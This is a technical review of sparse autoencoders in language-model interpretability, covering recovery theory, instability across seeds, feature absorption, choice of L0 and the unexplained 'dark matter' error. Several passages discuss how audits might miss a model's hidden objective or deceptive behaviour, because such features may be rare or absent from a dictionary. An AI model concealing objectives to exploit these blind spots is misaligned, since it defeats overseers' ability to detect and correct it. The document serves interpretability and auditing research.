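A stricter condition, which David Donoho and Michael Elad among others proved in the early 2000s, applies to any given set of directions. Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap between two different directions, meaning the largest dot product when its sign is ignored. Standard solvers recover the strengths exactly whenever the number of active features $k$ satisfies

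$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

Suppose that every active feature has strength 1. The readout for an active feature is at least $1 - (k-1)\mu$, because each of the other $k-1$ active features can subtract at most $\mu$. The readout for an absent feature is at most $k\mu$. Active features are certain to have larger readouts than absent ones if $1 - (k-1)\mu > k\mu$, which gives the condition above. With $\mu = 0.1$ and five active features, active readouts are at least 0.6 and absent ones are at most 0.5. With six, these limits become 0.5 and 0.6, so the guarantee no longer holds.

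In a dictionary with many more directions than dimensions, some pair of directions must overlap by at least about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions.

| Largest overlap $\mu$ | Active features covered | Dimensions needed for a large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | at least about 100 |
| 0.05 | 10 | at least about 400 |
| 0.0156 | 32 | at least about 4,100 |
| 0.01 | 50 | at least about 10,000 |

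SAEs on language models often use 50 or more directions per activation, at least ten times as many as the condition covers at an overlap of 0.1. The number of directions an SAE uses (its L0) may differ from the number of features that are really active. But in a model with 4,096 dimensions, no large dictionary could meet the condition with 50 active features, however its directions were arranged.

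The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so recovery can succeed without it. It allows for the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as possible and all the interference has the same sign. Suppose a million directions are chosen at random in 4,096 dimensions. The largest overlap between any two will be about 0.11, so the condition guarantees recovery for only up to about five active features. But a typical overlap is only 1/64, and is as likely to be negative as positive. If 50 features are active at strength 1, their interference on any one readout mostly cancels, leaving a typical error of $\sqrt{50}/64 \approx 0.11$. Even with a million features, it will then be rare for any absent feature to read above 0.6 or any active one to read below it, so a simple threshold at 0.6 will usually pick out the right 50.

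The feature directions in a language model are probably not random. If related features overlap more than unrelated ones and also tend to occur together, their interference adds up. For example, if twenty features are active at strength 1 and each overlaps an inactive related feature by 0.1, the inactive feature would appear to have strength 2, twice the strength of the active ones. Average-case results also allow rare failures, and an attacker may be able to find an input that causes one.

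Both kinds of guarantee apply only if the directions are already known. An SAE has to learn them, which requires further conditions on the data. The guarantees also require a solver that works out the strengths for each activation separately, often in many steps, and finding the sparsest answer is computationally intractable in general. An SAE's encoder makes only one pass. In the random example, a solver that had found the right 50 directions could then calculate their exact strengths, while a single pass of dot products would leave an error of about 0.11 in each. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Charles O'Neill and colleagues that encoders of this kind cannot achieve optimal recovery, and report that more expressive encoders recovered the features better. They suggest that the encoders' weakness may help explain why different SAEs don't always find the same features.

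### What training an SAE can miss

Training may settle on the wrong directions even if the right ones are recoverable in principle. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study this problem for SAEs and several related methods in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They start by assuming that activations are sums of sparse, non-negative features along fixed directions, then ask what solutions the training objective allows.

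They prove that a simplified version of the loss is *piecewise biconvex*. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads to the lowest level. As long as the same features switch on the same SAE units, the simplified loss is convex in the decoder's weights when the encoder is fixed, and convex in the encoder's weights when the decoder is fixed. It may not be convex in both together. For example, $(1 - ab)^2$ is convex in $a$ for any fixed $b$, and in $b$ for any fixed $a$. But at $a = b = 0$ its value is 1, and changing either number alone leaves it at 1, while changing both to 1 lowers it to 0. A point where changing either part alone can't lower the loss is called a partial minimum, and it is spurious if a better solution exists elsewhere.

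Tang and colleagues give an example with two features, along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and an SAE with two units. The first unit responds to both features and reconstructs each as $(0.5, 0.5)$, while the second never responds. The total squared error is 1. Giving each feature its own unit would reduce the error to zero, but small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot reduce it, so this solution is a spurious partial minimum. They prove that one exists for every achievable way of dividing the features among the units in which some unit responds to more than one feature. They use this result to explain *feature absorption*, in which, for example, a unit for dogs responds to every breed except border collies because another unit responds to those instead. They do not show how often training gets stuck at such points.

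A low loss may also be misleading. An SAE can reconstruct any activation perfectly without finding a single feature, by using two units for each neuron, one for its positive values and one for its negative values:

$$h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-h_i).$$

For 768 neurons this takes 1,536 units, about half of them active at any time. A strong sparsity penalty or a TopK limit would rule out this particular solution. Tang and colleagues' result concerns only reconstruction loss. In a small case with four features, they found an SAE with a loss close to zero whose directions matched none of the features.

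The simplified loss considers each feature separately, and it is close to the real loss only if features almost never occur together. Let $a$ be the average number of active features and $C$ the largest squared error on any input. In Tang and colleagues' theorem, the gap between the two losses is at most about $a^2 C$. If $a = 0.1$, so that about nine inputs in ten contain no features, the gap is at most 1% of $C$. If $a = 1$, the bound is $C$, which is uninformative because the real loss can't exceed $C$ anyway. With 50 active features, the bound is 2,500 times $C$. The proofs therefore provide very little information about SAEs on language models. Tang and colleagues list both this extreme sparsity and the assumption that features occur independently as limitations.

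Their experiments went beyond this range. They built a synthetic benchmark with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, in which positive overlaps were at most 0.1 and about ten features were active at a time. They trained SAEs with 16,000 units and counted a feature as recovered if some unit's direction matched it with a score above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. TopK SAEs recovered 84.9% of the features. SAEs with an ordinary ReLU recovered none, and their average best match was 0.205, whereas the best of 16,000 random directions would score about 0.15.

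A TopK SAE recovered 100% of the directions when it could use 32 units per activation, 93.9% with 64, and 86.7% with 128. The worst-case condition can be pessimistic, since it covers at most five active features and the SAE found every direction with about ten active. But the experimenters knew how many features were active, which nobody knows for a language model. Fixing 100 of the directions to their true values in advance, a technique they call feature anchoring, raised the TopK SAE's score on the remaining features only from 84.9% to 87.6%.

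Tang and colleagues also trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that represents images and text, and treated the average activation for each class of image as a stand-in for a true feature. Without anchoring, the three designs that had done best on the synthetic data recovered none of these stand-ins. Either the SAEs failed or class averages aren't the features that CLIP uses, and the experiment isn't enough to tell which.

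If a sparse autoencoder can reach almost zero loss and still miss every feature in data built to suit it, low loss on a language model doesn't show that an auditor has found every feature. This negative conclusion is safer than any guarantee, because one failure under ideal conditions is enough to establish it.

### Deriving directions and shapes from text

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) try to derive linear directions from next-word prediction. They describe text using yes-or-no concepts. They assume that the next word fixes the value of every concept, while the context fixes some and leaves the rest open. The model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of a context vector and a word vector. Suppose the odds it gives for a concept such as gender are the same whatever values the other concepts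 take, in every context that leaves gender open. Then the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", at least in the part of the space that such contexts use. They also prove, without the condition on odds, that gradient descent makes these differences parallel in a simplified part of the prediction task.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) assume that how often the names of two months occur near each other, after allowing for how common each word is, depends only on the time between the months. They make similar assumptions about years and places. They prove that word embeddings, which are vectors learned from such counts, one per word, will then arrange the months in a loop and the years along an open curve, and that a linear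 probe can read off positions in time or space. They also prove that, with a large enough vocabulary, the loop remains even if all counts for pairs of months are removed, because many other words, such as "ski", are also seasonal.

If Jiang and colleagues' premises held, researchers would have a reason to expect one fixed direction per concept among a model's word vectors, even for concepts they hadn't tested. One premise is that each word has a definite value for every concept, which Jiang and colleagues say may fail in practice. For example, "the" has no gender, and "bank" has several meanings. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the directions for a concept were almost perfectly parallel, with average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, a related prediction held in a weaker form. The average difference between French and Spanish versions of a sentence lined up better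 with the matching difference between words than with most unrelated ones.

Karkada and colleagues' result would let researchers use text to predict the shape of a representation before looking inside a model, and to expect the same shape in other models trained on similar text. The proof covers only word embeddings, in which a word has the same vector in every context. In a language model, the vector for "May" has to change depending on whether the word means the month or the verb. Karkada and colleagues observed the months' vectors forming a clearer circle from layer to layer when the prompt made the meaning clear, but they have no theory of how this happens. Their result supports linear readout, but not the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

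None of this work derives sparsity from training. Klindt et al. and Tang et al. assume that the variables are sparse, while the derivations of directions and shapes don't require sparsity. The theorems also don't cover the training that a chat model gets after it has learned to predict text, when developers train it to follow instructions and complete tasks. If a model acquired a hidden objective at that stage, a theory based only on next-word prediction might not apply to it.

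### Why an idealised theory can still be useful

Theorists can reply that a theory's assumptions don't have to be exactly true. Simon and colleagues point out that the ideal gas law accurately describes a real volume of gas, even though physicists derive it by assuming infinitely many particles. One of their examples from machine learning is the deep linear network, which leaves out every nonlinear step. Under certain starting conditions, theorists can solve its training exactly, and the solution shows that the network learns the strongest patterns in the data before the weaker ones. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones. Simon and colleagues accept that each nonlinear model theorists can solve captures only part of what real networks do, and that no unified framework has emerged.

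Karkada, who is also one of Simon's co-authors, offers good evidence for this reply. The curves that Karkada and colleagues derived for word embeddings closely matched the representations of months and years inside large language models, even though the proof doesn't cover such models. The theory also produced a new prediction that when a linear probe reads a year from the main components of its embedding, doubling the number of components should roughly halve the squared error. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia followed this trend.

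Such success is a reason to trust the theory for similar features, such as other dates and places. To apply it to a new feature, researchers need a list of words that express the feature, a position for each word, and counts from the training text. They have all of these for the months of the year, but they don't know which words to count for an objective that a model may be hiding.

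## Whether sparse autoencoders recover stable features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't check the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against one. Instead, they can change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the dictionary changes. If the units in the dictionary are the model's own features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them again.

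### Different random seeds

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Braun, Taylor and colleagues reported in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) that their results held up across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), which used larger dictionaries and the TopK design. They trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 units, on the same activations from the language model Pythia 160M, then matched the units one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. A pair counted as shared if the cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions of length 1) was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of the units passed. With a dictionary of 131,000 units trained on Llama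 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, 30% passed.

Training SAEs with more seeds reduced the share of unmatched units only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the units in each had no counterpart in the other eight, so the ninth run added roughly 11,500 units that the first eight lacked. Some of these unmatched units were easy to understand. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest partner in the second SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something else.

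Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space, not an exhaustive list of what the model uses. They attribute this to the SAE's loss, which has many local optima. Researchers who want theory first see this as a failure of identifiability. Joshi and colleagues say that an SAE's training result supports only the claim that its units form a sparse basis with low reconstruction error on the training data, which leaves open whether another basis would do as well. Researchers who rely on validation can accept all of this, because different ways of dividing up the same activations can each be reliable for their own purpose.

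The disagreement would also matter less if the units that appear in only some runs had little effect. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 units each on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They compared only decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52% of the units were stable (they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs), and about 10% were unstable (they reappeared in at most 5%). Stable units were active more than twice as often, so the team removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate. Even then, removing the stable units did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word predictions. Explanations of the unstable units mentioned fragments of words in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable units.

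Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable units are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. The worked example of superposition, with its three directions 120 degrees apart, shows how this can happen. Any point in the plane is a sum of at most two of those directions with positive strengths, and the same is true if we turn all three by 60 degrees. But the closest match between the old and new sets has a similarity of only 0.5, so comparing the units one by one would show no match.

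One test of the idea used synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared under nearly every random seed, while those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable units from one run spanned a region that closely resembled the one from another run, which is good evidence that the disagreement between runs is not pure noise. But the region effectively took up about 60% of all the dimensions, so an auditor who knows only that a feature lies inside it knows little about what the feature is. Even after training on 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments), about 8% of the units were still unstable.

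### Networks that have learned nothing

The comparison between trained and random networks that exposed misleading alignment maps is also informative for SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomized weights. To score a unit, they had a language model write an explanation based on texts that activated it, then use that explanation to judge whether marks in other texts picked out the words that activated the unit.

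The scores for random and trained networks were often similar, especially for larger models, as were several measures of reconstruction. Explanations did better than chance except in a control where each word received a new random vector every time it appeared. A likely reason is that a random network still receives ordinary text, in which most words are rare, and random weights can preserve the differences between words. An SAE can then devote a unit to a single word, which makes the unit easy to explain but gives no evidence of what the model learned.

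Two measures did separate trained networks from randomised ones. One is the entropy of a unit's activity over tokens, which is 0 if the unit responds to a single token and about 2.1 if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the units there tracked more abstract properties, but stayed low in randomised models. The other is stability across seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a random copy of GPT-2, the stable share collapsed, although the explanations could still score highly.

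Heap and colleagues' result undermines an inference researchers had often made, that if people can understand the units an SAE finds, the model computes with them. The paper doesn't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in randomly initialized ones.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised the SAE. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. In one baseline, each decoder direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting value throughout training. The causal editing test in the last row of the table involves changing one fact while preserving others, for example making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

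| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score of written explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is awkward for anyone who relies on causal tests, because a partly frozen SAE, whose directions stayed close to their random start, passed as easily as a trained one. But that SAE still had plenty of room to learn. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some feature at right angles to that start, while a random direction would typically have about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder directions completely, the causal editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the variance explained fell to 0.58 in the one comparison they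 describe in detail. Detecting a concept with one unit was hardly affected. Among tens of thousands of units, one will often track a given concept by luck.

They describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. A defender of validation can add that the edits worked, whichever dictionary produced them. A successful edit is evidence that a set of units can be used to change the model's behaviour. To argue that the units are the model's own features, researchers would need a test that the baselines fail.

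### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary has room for more specific units, and several of these can replace one general unit, which is called *feature splitting*. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, where an SAE had one unit for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for a capital "L". Such splitting is mostly harmless, since anyone who wants "starts with L" can combine the two. Leask and colleagues (2025) argue that SAE units are not basic units of analysis, because they vary with the size of the dictionary.

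*Feature absorption*, in which a specific unit replaces a general unit in some cases, is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as $(1, 0)$ and "is the word *short*" as $(0, 1)$, so its activation for "short" is $(1, 1)$. An SAE with one unit for each feature reconstructs this by activating both at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. If the second unit instead points along $(0.71, 0.71)$, it can reconstruct the activation alone at a strength of 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours a "starts with S" unit that doesn't activate on "short".

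Chanin and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Gemma-2-2B show absorption, in which a unit for a general feature fails to respond to some examples because a more specific unit represents the feature instead. One unit detected words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, with a maximum of 1), but it did not respond to "short", which activated a separate unit for that word. Ablating the "short" unit had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the experimenters removed the "starts with S" component from that unit's direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

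Absorption is a good case for theory because Chanin and colleagues proved that it lowers the loss whenever one feature occurs only together with another. Researchers who know the proof can expect gaps in any general unit before testing it. Experiments also exposed the gaps, but only because the experimenters already knew which words start with S and could train a linear probe for comparison. Nobody has a complete list of cases for a property such as deception, so a unit might miss one kind of deception without anyone noticing.

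### The wrong number of active units

Researchers usually treat an SAE's L0, its average number of active units, as a free choice between simplicity and accuracy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that there is a correct L0 and that most SAEs use a lower one.

Suppose that feature B is present 80% of the time when feature A is, and that both have strength 1 and point at right angles to each other. If the SAE can use only one unit for these activations, a unit that represents only A misses B completely and has an average squared error of 0.8. A unit that points halfway between A and B matches neither feature, but its average error is only 0.1, because its error is zero when both features occur and 0.5 when A occurs alone.

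Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same thing in a larger simulation with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. When they allowed only five active units, the trained SAE mixed the features but had a lower error (2.73) than an SAE given the correct directions (4.88). They also proved that when L0, the number of active units, is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. An SAE whose L0 is too high also mixes features, but many of its units remain correct.

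Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing a real model's L0, the average number of SAE units active per input, by measuring how similar the SAE's decoder directions are, since units that mix the same features will resemble each other. In their simulation, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200, and SAEs near that value were also the best at detecting labelled concepts. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. But the measure sometimes stays flat over a wide range, and they recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. A single L0 may also be too high for some units and too low for others.

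The best L0 also seems to depend on the task. In the earlier study of first letters in Gemma-2-2B, the clearest units came from SAEs with an L0 between about 25 and 100. This fits the view that different dictionaries are good for different purposes. That view doesn't help someone choose an L0 before searching for a hidden objective, because they have no score to maximise.

The effect of L0 also shows why agreement between seeds doesn't prove correctness. Different runs can make the same mistake if the loss rewards it. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised L0 from 32 to 80, the unstable share of units grew from about 5% to 12%, so a researcher who cared only about stability would choose a low L0, where mixing is worst. SAEs with an ordinary ReLU had only 0.3% unstable units, but they reconstructed the activations less well than TopK SAEs at a similar L0. In the synthetic benchmark of Tang and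 colleagues, ReLU SAEs recovered none of the true features.

### Remedies

Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, which limit how much the dictionary directions can vary by tying them to typical examples in the data. Soham Gadgil and colleagues proposed combining several SAEs with different seeds into an ensemble.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the units of several SAEs, but removed near-duplicates and kept only the 16,384 units most likely to reappear under a new seed. After brief further training, the resulting SAE explained almost as much variance as a standard one and did about as well on a common set of benchmarks. An SAE built from the least reproducible units did much worse. This method can therefore produce a more stable dictionary without a noticeable loss of accuracy, but it requires training several SAEs first. During the further training, some units drifted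 towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction. Pooling can't correct errors that all the seeds share, such as absorption.

### Safety claims that survive instability

Suppose a unit from one SAE flags 90 out of 100 deceptive answers in new conversations, and ablating it makes the model deceive less often. Both results hold even if another SAE doesn't find this unit, because they are about a direction in the model that the SAE only helped to locate. Absorption still limits how far the detection result generalizes, since the ten missed answers may all be of one kind, and future conversations may contain more of that kind.

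Researchers cannot claim that sparse autoencoders have found all of a model's features. An auditor who finds no sign of deception in one dictionary may have missed it, because another seed, size or L0 would have produced some different units. Combining dictionaries adds units, but in the Pythia experiment the ninth run was still adding thousands.

SAEs are most likely to miss rare features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features, some of which occurred thousands of times as often as others. All four explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK design recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. A feature that marks a hidden objective might be active only in the unusual situations where the objective affects what the model does, which would make it one of the rare features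 that these SAEs missed. Unstable units have a small average effect, but some could still be important, because a unit that matters in one conversation in a million has almost no effect on an average.

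## The part of the activations that sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to learn are still in the model. They end up, along with the SAE's other errors, in the difference between each activation and its reconstruction, $h - \hat h$, which is called *dark matter*. An auditor who has examined every unit in the SAE's dictionary has not examined the dark matter, and needs another way to measure its size and find out whether it affects the model's behaviour.

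### Measuring it in variance and in loss

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) gives the size of the dark matter relative to the activations. To find out how much the model depends on it, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, let the model finish its computation, and record how much worse it predicts the next word. They often compare this rise in loss with the rise they get by replacing the activation with zeros:

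$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zeros}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

Suppose a language model's loss is normally 2, rises to 12 when zeros replace the activations, and rises to 2.5 when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces them. The score is 95% because the reconstruction avoids 9.5 of the 10 points that zeros add to the loss, but a rise from 2 to 2.5 is still a serious loss of ability for a language model.

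In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's largest SAE, with 16 million units, on GPT-4's activations. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against zeroing the activations. But when its reconstructions replaced the activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute. The researchers prefer the second comparison because zeroing an activation damages predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well against it.

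### The constant in the scaling law

Gao's team also measured how the error falls as the dictionary grows. For an SAE with $n$ units, of which $k$ are active at a time, their formula for GPT-4 is

$$\mathrm{FVU} = e^{-0.50\, +\, 0.26 \ln k\, -\, 0.017 \ln n\, -\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} \;+\; e^{-1.32\, -\, 0.085 \ln k}.$$

The first term shrinks as $n$ grows. The second doesn't contain $n$ at all, so according to the formula no increase in dictionary size can reduce it. With 32 active units, the two terms come to the following:

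| Units in the dictionary | First term | Constant | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Allowing 128 active units lowers the constant only to about 0.18. Gao and colleagues had been unsure whether the formula should have a constant, but including one made it fit much better. They suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure besides sparse features or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise, which is much harder for a dictionary to capture.

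The formula describes a trend among dictionaries that are practical to train, and the constant can't be a mathematical limit. As they point out, an infinitely large dictionary could have a direction for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active unit, though nobody would learn anything from it.

It also covers only one layer of GPT-4. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted similar formulas to 844 public SAEs from all 68 layers of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The benefit of a larger dictionary varied from layer to layer, and the curvature of the set of activations predicted that benefit better than the layer's depth did. Only six layers had SAEs in enough sizes to estimate a constant. Within each model, the constant was higher where the set of activations was more curved, as one would expect if flat combinations of a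 few directions leave some error when they approximate a curved surface.

In the same study, SAEs trained on artificial data reconstructed flat shapes almost perfectly, and curvature was the best single predictor of the error that remained with the largest dictionary. Zaher and colleagues don't claim that this error would persist with an unlimited dictionary.

### Predicting an SAE's errors

The constant measures the size of the remainder but doesn't describe its contents. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for patterns in the errors. They ran 300 passages through Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and left out the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct. That left about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 to fit their predictions and the rest to test them.

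They first used linear probes to predict the squared length of each error from the original activation. The probes accounted for between 70% and 95% of the variation in squared length ($R^2$), though they did worse in the first and last few layers.

Errors made of missing features would behave this way. Suppose an SAE misses two features at right angles to each other, which have strengths 2 and 3 whenever they are present. The squared length of the error is 4 if only the first is present, 9 if only the second is, and 13 if both are. A probe along $(2, 3)$ gives the same values, because the first feature adds $2 \times 2 = 4$ to its output and the second adds $3 \times 3 = 9$.

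They then tried to predict the whole error, including its direction, by multiplying the activation by a fixed matrix $B$. This worked less well, with an $R^2$ between 15% and 72% depending on the SAE. The $R^2$ was lower for SAEs with larger dictionaries and for those with more active units. They call the part that $B$ predicts *linear error* and the rest *nonlinear error*. For example, if an SAE always reproduces the first of two numbers and always misses the second, its error is $(0, h_2)$, which a matrix can predict perfectly. A high $R^2$ therefore suggests that the SAE is missing whole subspaces. The reconstructions were also about 10% shorter than the activations, but this explains little of the linear error, which mostly pointed in a different direction from the activation.

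The size of the nonlinear error is the variance that remains unexplained after adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(h,\ \hat h + Bh\big).$$

In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, this number stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, if L0 stayed the same. It fell somewhat in the other layers tested, but those layers had few SAEs to compare. The number also fell as L0 increased.

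The next table uses made-up round numbers to show how such a decomposition works. Each column divides 100 units of variance, and the last column shows the split if the trend continues indefinitely.

| | Small dictionary | Larger dictionary | End of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the SAE | 70 | 78 | 82 |
| Linear error: features not yet learned | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Linear error: the rest | 3 | 3 | 3 |
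| Nonlinear error | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A matrix can predict 15 of the 30 units that the small dictionary leaves unexplained, so its $R^2$ is 50%. For the larger dictionary, it can predict 7 of 22, or 32%. The score falls because the larger dictionary has learned some of the features that made the error predictable. The nonlinear error is 15 units in both cases. Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of breakdown to real SAEs and found that some linear error would also remain if the trends continued.

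### How the two kinds of error differ

Three tests suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features than the linear part. The length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation than that of the linear error. An SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error. The units of the SAE trained on the nonlinear error also scored about five percentage points lower on a test of written explanations. The last two differences are small and come from the errors of a single SAE, so they show a difference of degree.

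The nonlinear part of the error contains information that later layers use. When the experimenters added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the error. First, they kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its one-pass encoder with a search procedure that finds better strengths for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Next, they used SAEs on earlier parts of the network to predict the error, since those parts add up to the activation. Each of these SAEs predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10% of the total error.

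### Nonlinear error without nonlinear features

This part of the error is called nonlinear because a matrix cannot predict it from the activation. An SAE can produce such errors even when every feature is a direction, so the nonlinear error does not necessarily consist of nonlinear features.

Part of an SAE's error can be nonlinear even when the features are linear and the dictionary is correct. In the example of three features at 120 degrees to one another, an SAE with the right dictionary reconstructs each feature perfectly on its own but makes the sum of two half as long as it should be. A matrix that predicted these errors would have to map both $w_1$ and $w_2$ to zero. It would then map $w_1 + w_2$ to zero as well, but the error there is $(0.25,\ 0.43)$.

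In Engels and colleagues' model of activations, an SAE's total error has three sources: features the SAE hasn't learned, error it adds while reconstructing features it has learned (*introduced error*), and a dense part of the activation that no small set of directions can capture. The dense part could be noise or nonlinear features.

They tested whether their method could tell these apart by using an SAE's own reconstructions as artificial activations, so that they knew every feature. When they added noise to the artificial activations, the estimate of the dense part closely followed the amount of noise (correlation 0.98), while the estimate of the nonlinear error barely changed with it (0.14). The nonlinear estimate did closely follow noise added to the SAE's output (0.90). This suggests that most of the nonlinear error in real models may come from the SAE. However, the evidence is indirect,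 and the method failed when they built artificial activations from random directions instead of an SAE's dictionary.

A matrix can predict some of a sparse autoencoder's error from the activations, but this doesn't prove that the missing features are linear, because a matrix could also predict dense noise confined to a separate subspace. Interventions, including those on circular and curved features, give better evidence about features.

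### Are the errors worse than random ones?

Early in 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation in GPT-2 with its SAE reconstruction changed the next-word predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. He called the SAE errors pathological. If SAEs systematically damaged the directions that matter most, a lower FVU would not necessarily mean a more faithful reconstruction.

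Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but argued that the comparison was unfair. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and random directions don't reflect this pattern. An earlier attempt at a better baseline moved each activation towards another one, but this also removed part of the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved the original activation along the difference between two others. They also tried the difference between two random vectors with the same overall pattern of variation as real activations.

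The effects of SAE errors no longer looked extreme compared with these baselines. At layer 6 they were nearly the same as those of the random vectors with a realistic pattern, but the match was worse at some other layers. The experiments covered only the smallest version of GPT-2, and they compared average effects, which can hide a few very harmful errors.

This is only partly reassuring for an auditor. The new baseline consists of differences between activations, which are combinations of features if the linear representation hypothesis is right. An error with about the same effect as this baseline is therefore as disruptive as a random change of content. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found another difference: GPT-2's output hardly changes when a real activation moves a short distance, but activations assembled from SAE units lacked this tolerance.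 Real activations therefore have some structure that a simple collection of units doesn't reproduce.

### Training on a single subject

One way to reduce the dark matter is to train an SAE on a single subject, so that it has less to learn. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. Their company, Parsed, works on this kind of specialised model analysis. The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than Google's general-purpose SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2, at every L0 they tried. They also had units for topics such as infectious mononucleosis, while the general-purpose SAEs tended to have units for common words such as "often".

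A matrix could predict less of the medical SAEs' errors than of the general-purpose SAEs' errors. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller but more purely nonlinear, and report that the medical SAEs had a higher nonlinear FVU. The narrower training seems to have recovered missing linear features without removing the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern when they made dictionaries larger.

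### Error terms in attribution graphs

Researchers who trace a model's computation have to account for the dark matter. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, introduced *attribution graphs*, which show how active features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. The features come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a component's output from its input instead of reconstructing one activation. When transcoders alone replaced those components in an 18-layer model, the resulting "replacement model" matched the original's output in only about half of cases.

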